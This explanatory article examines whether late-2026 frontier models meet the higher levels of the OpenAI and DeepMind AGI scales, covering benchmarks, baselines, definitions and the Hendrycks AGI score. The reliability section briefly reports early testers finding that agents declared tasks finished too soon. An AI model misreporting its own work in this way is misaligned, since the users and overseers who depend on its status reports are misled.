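# Whether frontier AI systems have reached the higher levels of AGI capability scales

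## What does it mean for an AI system to reach a higher capability level?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability at or above human level. Sources differ on how broad and how strong that ability must be, and on which people it should be compared with. Several organisations, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published capability scales, which are ordered sets of levels for describing how far an AI system has progressed. The scales began to matter outside research in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

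### One fault, three kinds of system

The systems at issue are built on language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next word. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers next-word prediction an unusually broad skill, because doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world.

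Suppose an online shop's program applies a discount twice whenever a customer reloads the payment page, and a programmer wants the fault gone.

With a chatbot, which is a language model adapted for conversation, the programmer pastes in some code and describes the symptom. The model answers immediately, naming a likely cause and offering corrected lines. The programmer copies them over, runs the program, and comes back if the fault is still there. The programmer does all the testing and also chooses which code to paste in, which is often the hard part.

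A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Given the same pasted code, it traces the discount, considers rounding as the cause, rules it out, and concludes that the reload sends the order a second time. Its answer is more likely to be right because it can discard wrong explanations first, but nobody has run the code yet to check.

An agent is a model connected to tools that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Here the programmer gives the agent the customers' complaint and access to the whole code base. The model outputs a command to search the files. Software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then outputs the next command. In this way the agent reproduces the fault, writes a test that fails because of it, edits the code and runs every test. The tests show that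 the edit has broken refunds, so the agent tries something else, and it stops when all the tests pass. The programmer then reviews the finished change.

The software that runs this loop is called the harness (some sources say scaffold). It gives the model its tools and memory and controls what the model sees. The same model can run in all three set-ups, which makes it hard to place the model alone on a scale, because a score reflects both the model and the harness. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, reports a gap of 37 percentage points on the same set of questions, depending only on how the model was connected to them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes an ambitious set-up in which a model works on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinates hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand,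 each with its own part of the job.

### Benchmarks and the people behind them

Most evidence about levels comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The discount fault would make a good benchmark task because it is verifiable, meaning that anyone can check the result quickly and objectively by running the tests. Formal proofs are also verifiable, because a program called a proof checker can check every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and such a formalisation can be checked this way.

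Tests alone can't judge the quality of much valuable work. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access to GPT-6, had it build a web version of the Library of Alexandria around 250 BC, with readable scrolls and several competing accounts of how the library ended. Huxiu rightly notes that this combines the jobs of five trades, from programming to historical research. Someone who knows the history has to look at the result to establish whether it is good. Evidence on AI progress is therefore most plentiful for work that is easy to check, and it will probably be scarcer towards the top of any scale, where the levels concern invention and running organisations.

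To compare a system's score with human performance, researchers also need a human baseline, which is the measured performance or working time of people on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives players an unfamiliar abstract game without stating the rules or the goal, and counts the actions they take to win. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels, according to a statement by the foundation's Greg Kamradt that OpenAI published with the model. Huxiu explains that this baseline was the median of the ordinary people who took part. The same run would have produced a less impressive figure against the best players, so the result depends on the choice of baseline as well as on the model.

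Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that top scores become so high that the benchmark no longer separates strong systems. In the comparison table that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, the five models score between 79.5% and 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, which leaves little room for improvement. They score between 32.4% and 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, which leaves more room for the next generation to improve. Saturation shows that a test has become too easy for the systems, but showing that they have reached a higher capability level requires harder tasks.

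### Where the term AGI came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology, though hardly anyone noticed. He meant systems "that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take the place of people in almost any industrial or military operation.

Today's term comes from a second, independent coinage around 2002 (accounts differ by a year). The researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". "Strong AI" was more or less taken, since philosophers used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed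 computer really has a mind. Its opposite, "weak AI", also seemed insulting to people who had built good chess programs. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel acknowledges that the chosen term is imperfect, because no real intelligence is totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

Weaknesses in the definition of AGI mattered little while AGI was a distant hope, but they matter now. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which leaves open which tasks and which people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that "human-level" does not pick out a definite property, because humans vary enormously in education, culture and access to tools, and no standard collection of tasks exists. Generality and skill are also separate properties. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but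 narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Because of that generality, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived.

Another weakness of a single threshold is that people move it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability once thought uniquely human, we start to regard that ability as merely mechanical. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives chess as the standard example, since it had stood for thinking itself but lost that status soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls the term AGI "a constantly moving goalpost".

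*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a scale of levels to address disagreement over what counts as AGI. The scale was inspired by the levels of driving automation, which let regulators and engineers discuss self-driving cars without first agreeing on when a car truly drives itself. A graded scale can include several definitions of AGI at different levels. It can also link particular risks to particular levels, so policymakers need not wait for a single moment when AGI arrives.

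On this approach, a system reaches a level by meeting a minimum standard on most of a wide range of tasks, so a few brilliant results are not enough. This requirement matters because today's systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. It also makes a claim to a level easier to refute than to confirm. Morris and colleagues note that a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. To confirm the claim, its defenders need a broad benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks, and the system has to pass most of it. Morris and colleagues expect the share of tasks required to be very high, though probably below 100%, and do not give a number.

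Levels spread the old ambiguities across several thresholds without removing them, which is a limited improvement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the DeepMind scale with making it harder to shift a yes-or-no goalpost, but objects that there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Someone can still move the thresholds, though the change is easier to see.

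### Four questions that people run together

The claim that an AI system has reached the next capability level can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement about AGI comes from people using different meanings.

Most benchmarks measure what a system can do at its best. Anthropic's table, for instance, reports each model at its highest available effort unless otherwise noted. Morris and colleagues want capability scales to measure the same thing, so that a system qualifies if it demonstrably can do the tasks, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Users may get worse results than the rating suggests. For example, they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle and perhaps only competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best pictures.

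Capability depends partly on reliability, especially in long tasks, where small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, it completes a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. To reach 80%, it would need to get 99.8% of its steps right. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so this calculation underestimates their success, but measurements also show that they are less reliable on longer tasks. Huxiu reports that the length of task GPT-6 Astra can handle alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, so an enthusiast and a sceptic can each cite an accurate figure for the same model.

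Averages also hide how odd the failures can be. Theo Browne, a reviewer quoted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026), told OpenAI's newest model to make a new level for the game Outer Wilds. The model managed a large group of subagents quite well, but two hours in it stopped to ask which of two cryptically named video files one of its own internal reviewers should write to. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that other early testers encountered unproductive loops and tasks declared finished too soon. OpenAI responded that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements. These anecdotes don't establish a failure rate, but they describe a kind of failure that a competent human contractor would rarely produce.

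Developers and users decide what an AI system is allowed to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, and illustrates this by varying how much the user has to be involved while keeping the agent's model, tools and working environment the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards in cybersecurity and biology that send many queries to less capable models, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. Testing the model's knowledge of biology through Fable would therefore measure the safeguards. A longer unsupervised run also doesn't always indicate a better system. In an OpenAI demonstration that Huxiu describes, an older model worked silently for 13 minutes when given a request for a job-hunting website for a career changer, then delivered one, whereas GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20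 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into.

A higher capability level could mean a larger effect on the economy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that generality alone does not transform a society. The technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and give rise to complementary inventions, and law, habit and management can slow all of that down. Test scores move much faster than industries can reorganise. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, Anthropic's score rose from 17.9% with Fable 5.1 to 41.3% with Fable 5.2. The early evidence on jobs is mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which heavy users of AI were more likely to be adding staff, and a finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than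 expected.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", which combines separate questions about skill, independence and economic value. A system could meet one of these criteria but not another, and the definition gives no guidance on what to call such a system.

### The strongest models of December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Three families lead among the models available to the public. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. Google's Gemini 4 comes in two versions, Argon and Carbon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first on 13 October, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu,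 2026) announced the second on 10 November.

Fable 5.2 has the best claim to first place. It scores highest on most of the tests in Anthropic's table, but Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic chose those tests, and its table compares Fable with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of OpenAI's current model. Willison, an independent programmer, found that the newer Astra also did not score quite as high as Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

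Laboratories have stronger models than the ones they have released, and even a gap of a few months can matter a good deal. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and let only a handful of organisations use it, then released a public version less than three months later. OpenAI announced on 1 August that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics, a month before customers could use the model. Tests of public models therefore show only the minimum that AI can do, and outsiders have to judge unreleased models largely from what the companies choose to publish.

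We need to establish how high the strongest models now rank on the published scales, and what evidence would show that one of them had moved up a level.

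## How do OpenAI and Google DeepMind define the levels?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each divide the path to AGI into five levels. OpenAI's levels are kinds of activity, from conversation to the work of a whole organisation. DeepMind's levels measure how well a system performs compared with skilled people, and over how wide a range of tasks. The same model can therefore correctly be rated high on one scale and low on the other.

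### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented its scale to employees on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. Press coverage gave two versions of the wording. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the short phrases used for each level in an internal document that Bloomberg reproduced. NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving* gives fuller descriptions.

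| Level | Phrase in the internal document | Fuller description in the press |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Can talk with people in ordinary language |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
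| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

The short phrase and the fuller description differ most at level 3. A program that books a restaurant table takes actions, so it satisfies the short phrase, but the fuller description requires working for a user over several days, which is much harder. At level 4, a good search engine satisfies the short phrase because it aids in invention, though it doesn't come up with the innovation itself, as the fuller description requires. The fuller description of level 2 doesn't specify the subject of the doctorate, and matching a historian on chemistry problems would be easy. It also compares the system with a person who has no tools, which lowers the standard further because working scientists rely on reference books and software.

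OpenAI has never specified the tasks that would test these descriptions, the score a system needs, how often it must succeed, or how much human help it may have. If an agent spent three days preparing a company's accounts and got them right seven times out of ten, with an accountant answering its questions, OpenAI's published descriptions would not be enough to determine whether it was at level 3. The executives who drew up the levels considered them a work in progress and planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and the board. On 23 July 2024 the company posted on X that it would "share more soon", the technology site Fanatical Futurist (2024) reports.

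Without official tests, people choose which benchmark belongs to which level. In October 2024 the reasoning model o1-preview scored only 7.7% on SciCode, a set of 80 programming problems from scientific research. The video commentary *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024) considered the benchmark a better fit for level 4 than level 2, so the low score didn't count against OpenAI's claim to have reached level 2. That is a reasonable view of SciCode, but anyone could protect a claim by assigning whatever test the system fails to a higher level. Axios suspected that the phrase "human-level problem solving" could itself be as hard to define as AGI.

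None of OpenAI's five levels is labelled AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI arrives at level 5, level 4, or an unlisted level 6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Bloomberg in January 2025 that for each level, you can find people who would call it AGI.

The answer mattered commercially because, under OpenAI's rules at the time, its board decided when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology that came before it. Goldman concluded that reaching AGI would benefit OpenAI. By contrast, the video's maker thought the clause rewarded making the definition of AGI as demanding as possible, and wondered whether this explained why the levels were so demanding. A demanding definition would have suited Microsoft, but it is harder to see what OpenAI would have gained from one.

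### Where OpenAI has placed its own products

At the July 2024 meeting, executives told staff that OpenAI was at level 1 and about to reach level 2. They also demonstrated a research project based on GPT-4 that, in the company's view, showed some human-like reasoning.

Two months later OpenAI released a preview of o1. On 18 September Altman said that o1 was taking the company to the beginning of level 2, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). About two weeks later, at OpenAI's developer conference, he said the company had "clearly got to level two" with o1. The second claim was firmer, but Altman did not give a test for reaching level 2 in either statement.

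The video's maker suggested an informal test of whether it is now easier to write a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult fails, or the reverse. The test is sensible because it compares the model with people directly, but the result depends on who writes the problems. The video's maker had also built SimpleBench, a benchmark on which people still beat the models.

OpenAI announced its arrival at level 3 more cautiously. On 23 January 2025 it released Operator, an agent that uses its own web browser (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). At the end of the launch video, a presenter called it "the beginning of our step into Agents Level 3 on our tiers" (GoTranscript, *Introducing Operator*). Operator had just spent about 15 minutes on errands such as buying tickets and ordering pizza, pausing for confirmation before any step with real consequences. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld,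 a test of computer use on which people scored 72.4%, and also scored below people on WebArena, a test of using websites.

Operator took actions, so it met the short description of level 3. It fell far short of the fuller description, which calls for several days of work, because a user had to stay close by even for a few errands.

OpenAI measures its more recent milestones differently. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is more precise than any of the five levels because it specifies the kind of task, its length and the supervision. The tasks resemble level 3 in length and level 4 in subject, so the definition doesn't match a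 single level. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Axios reports that when Brockman spoke of AGI that same month, he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition. A scale with published tests would have given them a basis for judging.

In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Companies can measure perplexity far more easily than innovation, which helps if several of them have to follow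 the same rule. But perplexity doesn't directly measure whether a system can work for days or invent anything. OpenAI has not proposed a value for the first limit.

### DeepMind's principles and grid

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and accounts of AGI for what each gets right, and arrived at six principles. They judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so AGI requires neither consciousness nor a brain-like design. They require performance as well as generality. They count cognitive tasks but not physical ones, so AGI need not be able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, a test proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They also count metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

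The other three principles concern how to measure progress. A system's rating depends on the abilities it demonstrates, even if nobody deploys it. Test tasks should have ecological validity, meaning they resemble real tasks people value, even if those are harder to score. For instance, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 to turn into $1 million over several months. Morris and colleagues like the test's complexity but consider profit too narrow a goal, and one that could encourage harmful behaviour. Finally, a definition should describe stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

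The resulting grid has a row for each level of performance and separate columns for narrow systems, which are built for a clearly limited set of tasks, and general ones.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing tasks through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
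| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the original paper. Morris and colleagues changed the name in a revision dated September 2025, but many articles still use the old one. The revision kept the ratings from September 2023, so its statement that no public system has reached Competent AGI does not cover the models of 2025 or 2026.

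Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI. They were Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. According to the paper, Competent AGI most closely matches many earlier definitions of AGI, including Legg's, while OpenAI's charter definition fits Exceptional better. A system could therefore meet Legg's definition two levels before it met OpenAI's.

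The phrase "skilled adults" makes Competent a more demanding level than it sounds. A system's Japanese translation is compared only with the work of people who know Japanese, and its programming only with the work of people who can program. To be Competent AGI, it has to match the median practitioner in most cognitive skills. Probably no human could do that, because a person who is a decent programmer, translator, accountant and radiologist would still be a beginner at most other things.

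### How many tasks are "most tasks"?

A general system's level is the highest one whose minimum performance it meets on most tasks. For example, a model that performs at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of cognitive tasks, and at the 30th percentile on the other 40%, would get the level that covers 95th-percentile performance.

If "most" means more than half, the model is Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile on 60% of tasks. If "most" means 90%, the model isn't even Competent, because it reaches the 50th percentile on only the same 60% of tasks. It would then be Emerging, assuming that someone at the 30th percentile of skilled adults is at least as good as an unskilled person.

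This model is at level 3 (Expert) if the cut-off is 60% or lower, and at level 1 (Emerging) if it is higher. No cut-off puts it at level 2 (Competent), but a summary based on its average percentile, 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 30 = 69, would.

The cut-off also changes what the rating measures. With a cut-off of 90%, the level depends on the system's results near the bottom of its range, and its best results make no difference. If the cut-off is just above half, the level depends on the middle of the range, so a system can reach it while failing badly at almost half of all tasks.

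Morris and colleagues' wording fits both readings, because they write of passing "the majority" of a future benchmark but expect the required share to be very high. The stricter reading fits better with how easily they let critics refute a claim. Under the stricter reading, the model in the example is Emerging, the same level as the original ChatGPT, even though it outperforms 19 out of 20 specialists on most tasks. A single rating leaves out a lot in this case, which is presumably why Morris and colleagues want developers to document the mixture of levels behind it.

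A model's level also depends on the list of tasks. Suppose the benchmark has ten tasks and the model is strong on six, including programming. If the designers split programming into five tasks and the model is strong on all five, it is now strong on ten tasks out of 14, or 71%. With a cut-off of two-thirds, the same model moves from level 1 to level 3. Morris and colleagues don't propose a list, and they leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required. DeepMind returned to the problem in 2026 with a taxonomy of cognitive abilities.

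Even with an agreed list, the upper thresholds would be hard to measure. Suppose researchers recruit 50 skilled adults at random for one task, and the system beats them all. The group has about a 60% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of including nobody from the top 1%, so the result doesn't show that the system is Exceptional. The researchers would need hundreds of skilled people for each task, and a way to rank their work when it has no single right answer. They would also have to decide whether participants may use AI tools, which Morris and colleagues leave open.

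### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues use six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5, to describe how independently a system works, which DeepMind's performance levels don't specify. The autonomy levels depend on how people and the AI divide the work.

At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker, and the person stays in full control. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. At level 3 it is a collaborator that shares in setting goals and dividing up tasks. At level 4, "AI as an Expert", the AI leads and the person gives guidance or handles parts of the job. At level 5, "AI as an Agent", the AI is fully autonomous.

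More capable systems can be given more autonomy, but they don't have to be. Morris and colleagues predicted that AI would be likely to work as a consultant at the Emerging AGI level, as a collaborator at Competent AGI, and as a fully autonomous agent only at Exceptional AGI or superintelligence.

The agents that companies now sell, which can work for hours or days, don't necessarily disprove that prediction, because DeepMind defines "agent" more strictly. At level 5 of its scale, an agent acts as people want without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. OpenAI's Operator, which asked for confirmation before each purchase, was much closer to a consultant. Morris and colleagues also allowed that a system with uneven skills could have more autonomy on the tasks it does best, so a good programming agent wouldn't prove them wrong. The prediction is therefore sensible but hard to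 test.

The scales are easy to confuse because they use the same words for different levels. "Agents" are level 3 of OpenAI's scale but the top level of DeepMind's autonomy scale, and "Expert" is level 3 on DeepMind's performance scale but level 4 on its autonomy scale. Axios reported in 2024 that neither company's levels mention AI acting without human direction, which overlooks DeepMind's autonomy levels.

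### Activity against skill

The two scales can rank the same system differently. An agent that handles a small firm's invoices for a week without help, but does it worse than most bookkeepers, would fit the fuller description of OpenAI's level 3. On DeepMind's scale, it would be below Competent even at bookkeeping. A model without any tools that answers questions better than nine in ten specialists, in nearly every field, could be Expert AGI on DeepMind's scale if the benchmark consisted mostly of questions. It would be at level 2 on OpenAI's scale because it never takes an action.

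OpenAI's scale describes what someone could hand over to the system, such as a question, a week's work or a research problem, so an employer can understand it without knowing statistics. DeepMind's scale is easier to turn into a measurement because it sets a minimum for each level and specifies the people to compare with. However, it requires an enormous benchmark before anyone can assign a general rating with confidence. OpenAI's scale needs definitions first, since nobody can design a fair test of "the work of an organization" without knowing which organization and how well the system has to do the work.

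### Do OpenAI's upper levels describe superintelligence?

Some critics object that OpenAI's scale is meant to track progress towards human-level AI but runs well past it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general domains. He distinguishes three forms: a mind like ours but much faster, a mind that thinks much better, and a large number of lesser minds that together outperform anything that exists now. Level 5 resembles the third form. Level 4 could require the second, if "new innovations" means ideas that the best human inventors have failed to find. Even level 2 might count as the first, because a model that can match someone with a doctorate usually works far faster.

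The argument about speed is the weakest. A system that solves basic problems quickly doesn't greatly outperform the best minds, who have no trouble with basic problems either. OpenAI's level 4 doesn't require superhuman ability, because human inventors aren't superhuman and the phrase "aid in invention" would cover a good laboratory assistant.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's Level 5, a system that can do the work of an organisation, counts as superintelligence. A system that could do the work of a large hospital would outperform every individual at that work, since nobody can do it alone. But matching a hospital is different from greatly outperforming everything we have, since hospitals already exist. A system that replaced a smaller organisation, such as a three-person bookkeeping firm, might need no ability outside the normal human range, and on DeepMind's scale it could be only Competent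 at a narrow set of tasks. DeepMind reserves "superintelligence" for systems that do a wide range of tasks better than anyone can.

The objection therefore holds only on the most demanding readings of levels 4 and 5, which OpenAI has never ruled out. A system announced as level 5 could be anything from an automated bookkeeping firm to something more capable than any institution on Earth.

### Could the levels arrive out of order?

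OpenAI's definitions don't require AI to reach the levels in order, although the numbering suggests that it will. Many people can work independently for days (level 3) without the problem-solving skills of someone with a doctorate (level 2), and many organizations (level 5), such as taxi firms and grocery shops, employ nobody with a doctorate. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, helps scientists make discoveries, so it arguably meets OpenAI's short description of level 4, but it can't hold a conversation, which is level 1.

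OpenAI could reply that it meant the scale for general-purpose systems built on language models, where each level requires the abilities of the one before. Altman made part of this argument in September 2024, when he predicted that reaching level 2 would enable level 3 "relatively quickly". He had good reason to expect this, because an agent that can't work out why a step failed will struggle to complete a long task.

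The later levels depend less on each other. A model might find a new proof in one long session of reasoning, without spending days acting for a user. A company might give its routine work to thousands of agents that invent nothing, which would put level 5 before level 4. Goldman also thought OpenAI might skip a level or two after a sudden breakthrough. The sequence is best read as a forecast to be checked against actual systems.

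DeepMind's performance levels can't conflict in this way, because a system that beats 90% of skilled adults at a task has also beaten 50% of them. A system can still jump from level 1 to level 3, as the uneven model in the example would if it became strong on enough extra tasks to pass the cut-off. The levels also don't fix the order in which a system acquires particular skills. Morris and colleagues warn that a system that became good at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous, and its overall level might be the same as that of a system that learned them in the opposite order.

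## Can general intelligence be expressed as a percentage score?

DeepMind did not supply the list of tasks that its levels require. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors offered one in *A Definition of AGI*. A system's results on these tasks add up to a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

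A percentage score is easy to understand, but readers can misread it easily too. GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it could do 57% of people's jobs, or that the remaining 43 points will come as quickly as the last 30.

### The standard and the theory behind it

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The comparison is with one person, so the system doesn't need the combined expertise of all educated people. This standard is less demanding than DeepMind's Competent AGI, which must match the median practitioner in most skills. The definition excludes physical abilities, and the score is not meant to predict which jobs AI will automate.

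"A Definition of AGI" bases its list of an educated adult's abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to be good at mazes, the two skills probably draw on a common ability. CHC theory arranges the results of over a century of such studies in three tiers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major clinical intelligence tests now follow it.

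The AGI score covers ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, and divides each ability's points among narrower abilities. Some of these have numerical pass marks. For example, a model earns both points for science if it gets the top grade in two of three subjects in the Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils take for university credit. For others, a person grades the model's answers to sample questions, so two graders could reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to judge whether the grading is reasonable.

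A score of 100% requires more than the phrase "well-educated" suggests, including competition-level algebra and the ability to generate short videos, which no person can do unaided. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that 100% describes a "highly proficient" individual, not merely someone with a college degree. Most well-educated adults would presumably score lower, and it would help to know by how much, but the paper scores only the two models.

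### GPT-5, ability by ability

| Ability (10 points each) | Examples of what a model has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Pass school exams, recognise a famous song | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
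| Working memory | Reverse a list, answer questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Read a clock, fold a cube mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech, compare two notes | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a flash, do quick sums | 3 | 3 |
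| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 lost only one point across the three abilities closest to schoolwork, and that was for culture. GPT-4 had struggled even to count the letters in a word, because language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long.

Reasoning improved most. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind, which is understanding what other people know or believe. Hendrycks and colleagues tested induction with two private sets of Raven's matrices, which are puzzles about completing a pattern of shapes. They gave the puzzles once in pictures and once in words. For each format, a model gets no points if it scores below the human median, one if it scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two if it scores higher. GPT-5 earned two of the four points. It earned none for adaptation, where the model sorts cards by an unstated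 rule, is told only whether each choice is right, and has to notice when the rule changes.

Working memory is the information a system can retain during a task. GPT-5 handled lists of words and digits perfectly but earned no points for remembering sounds and only one of four for images and video.

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which is tested with a stricter procedure. The tester shows the model something, starts a new session, and asks about it there, often after 48 hours' worth of other experiences and with external tools switched off. The model might have to recall a phone number, the plot of a 3,000-word story, or a cipher that it learned under a made-up name. Another test checks whether the model still uses the Oxford comma, without a reminder, a week after a user asks for it. An ordinary conversation doesn't change a language model's parameters, the numbers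 set during training that encode what it has learned, so nothing carries over once the text of the conversation is gone.

Retrieval concerns knowledge the model already has. GPT-5 earned four of the six points for producing names and ideas quickly, but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false answers. To earn those four points, a model must answer a set of short factual questions without searching and hallucinate on fewer than 5% of them.

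GPT-5 could recognise and produce images reasonably well, but it scored zero on visual reasoning, where a model gets both points if it scores above 80% on each of five benchmarks and none otherwise. It transcribed speech at the human level but failed at rhythm and pitch. It also failed seven of the ten speed tests, partly because it processed images and sound slowly. Any time a reasoning model spends thinking counts against it on these tests.

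GPT-5 fell 43 points short of a full score, losing ten in memory storage, seven in speed, and six each in working memory, retrieval and vision. It lost only three in reasoning and none in mathematics. Its exam results alone would suggest a much higher total.

### What has changed since GPT-5

In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so estimates for newer models have to come from other tests.

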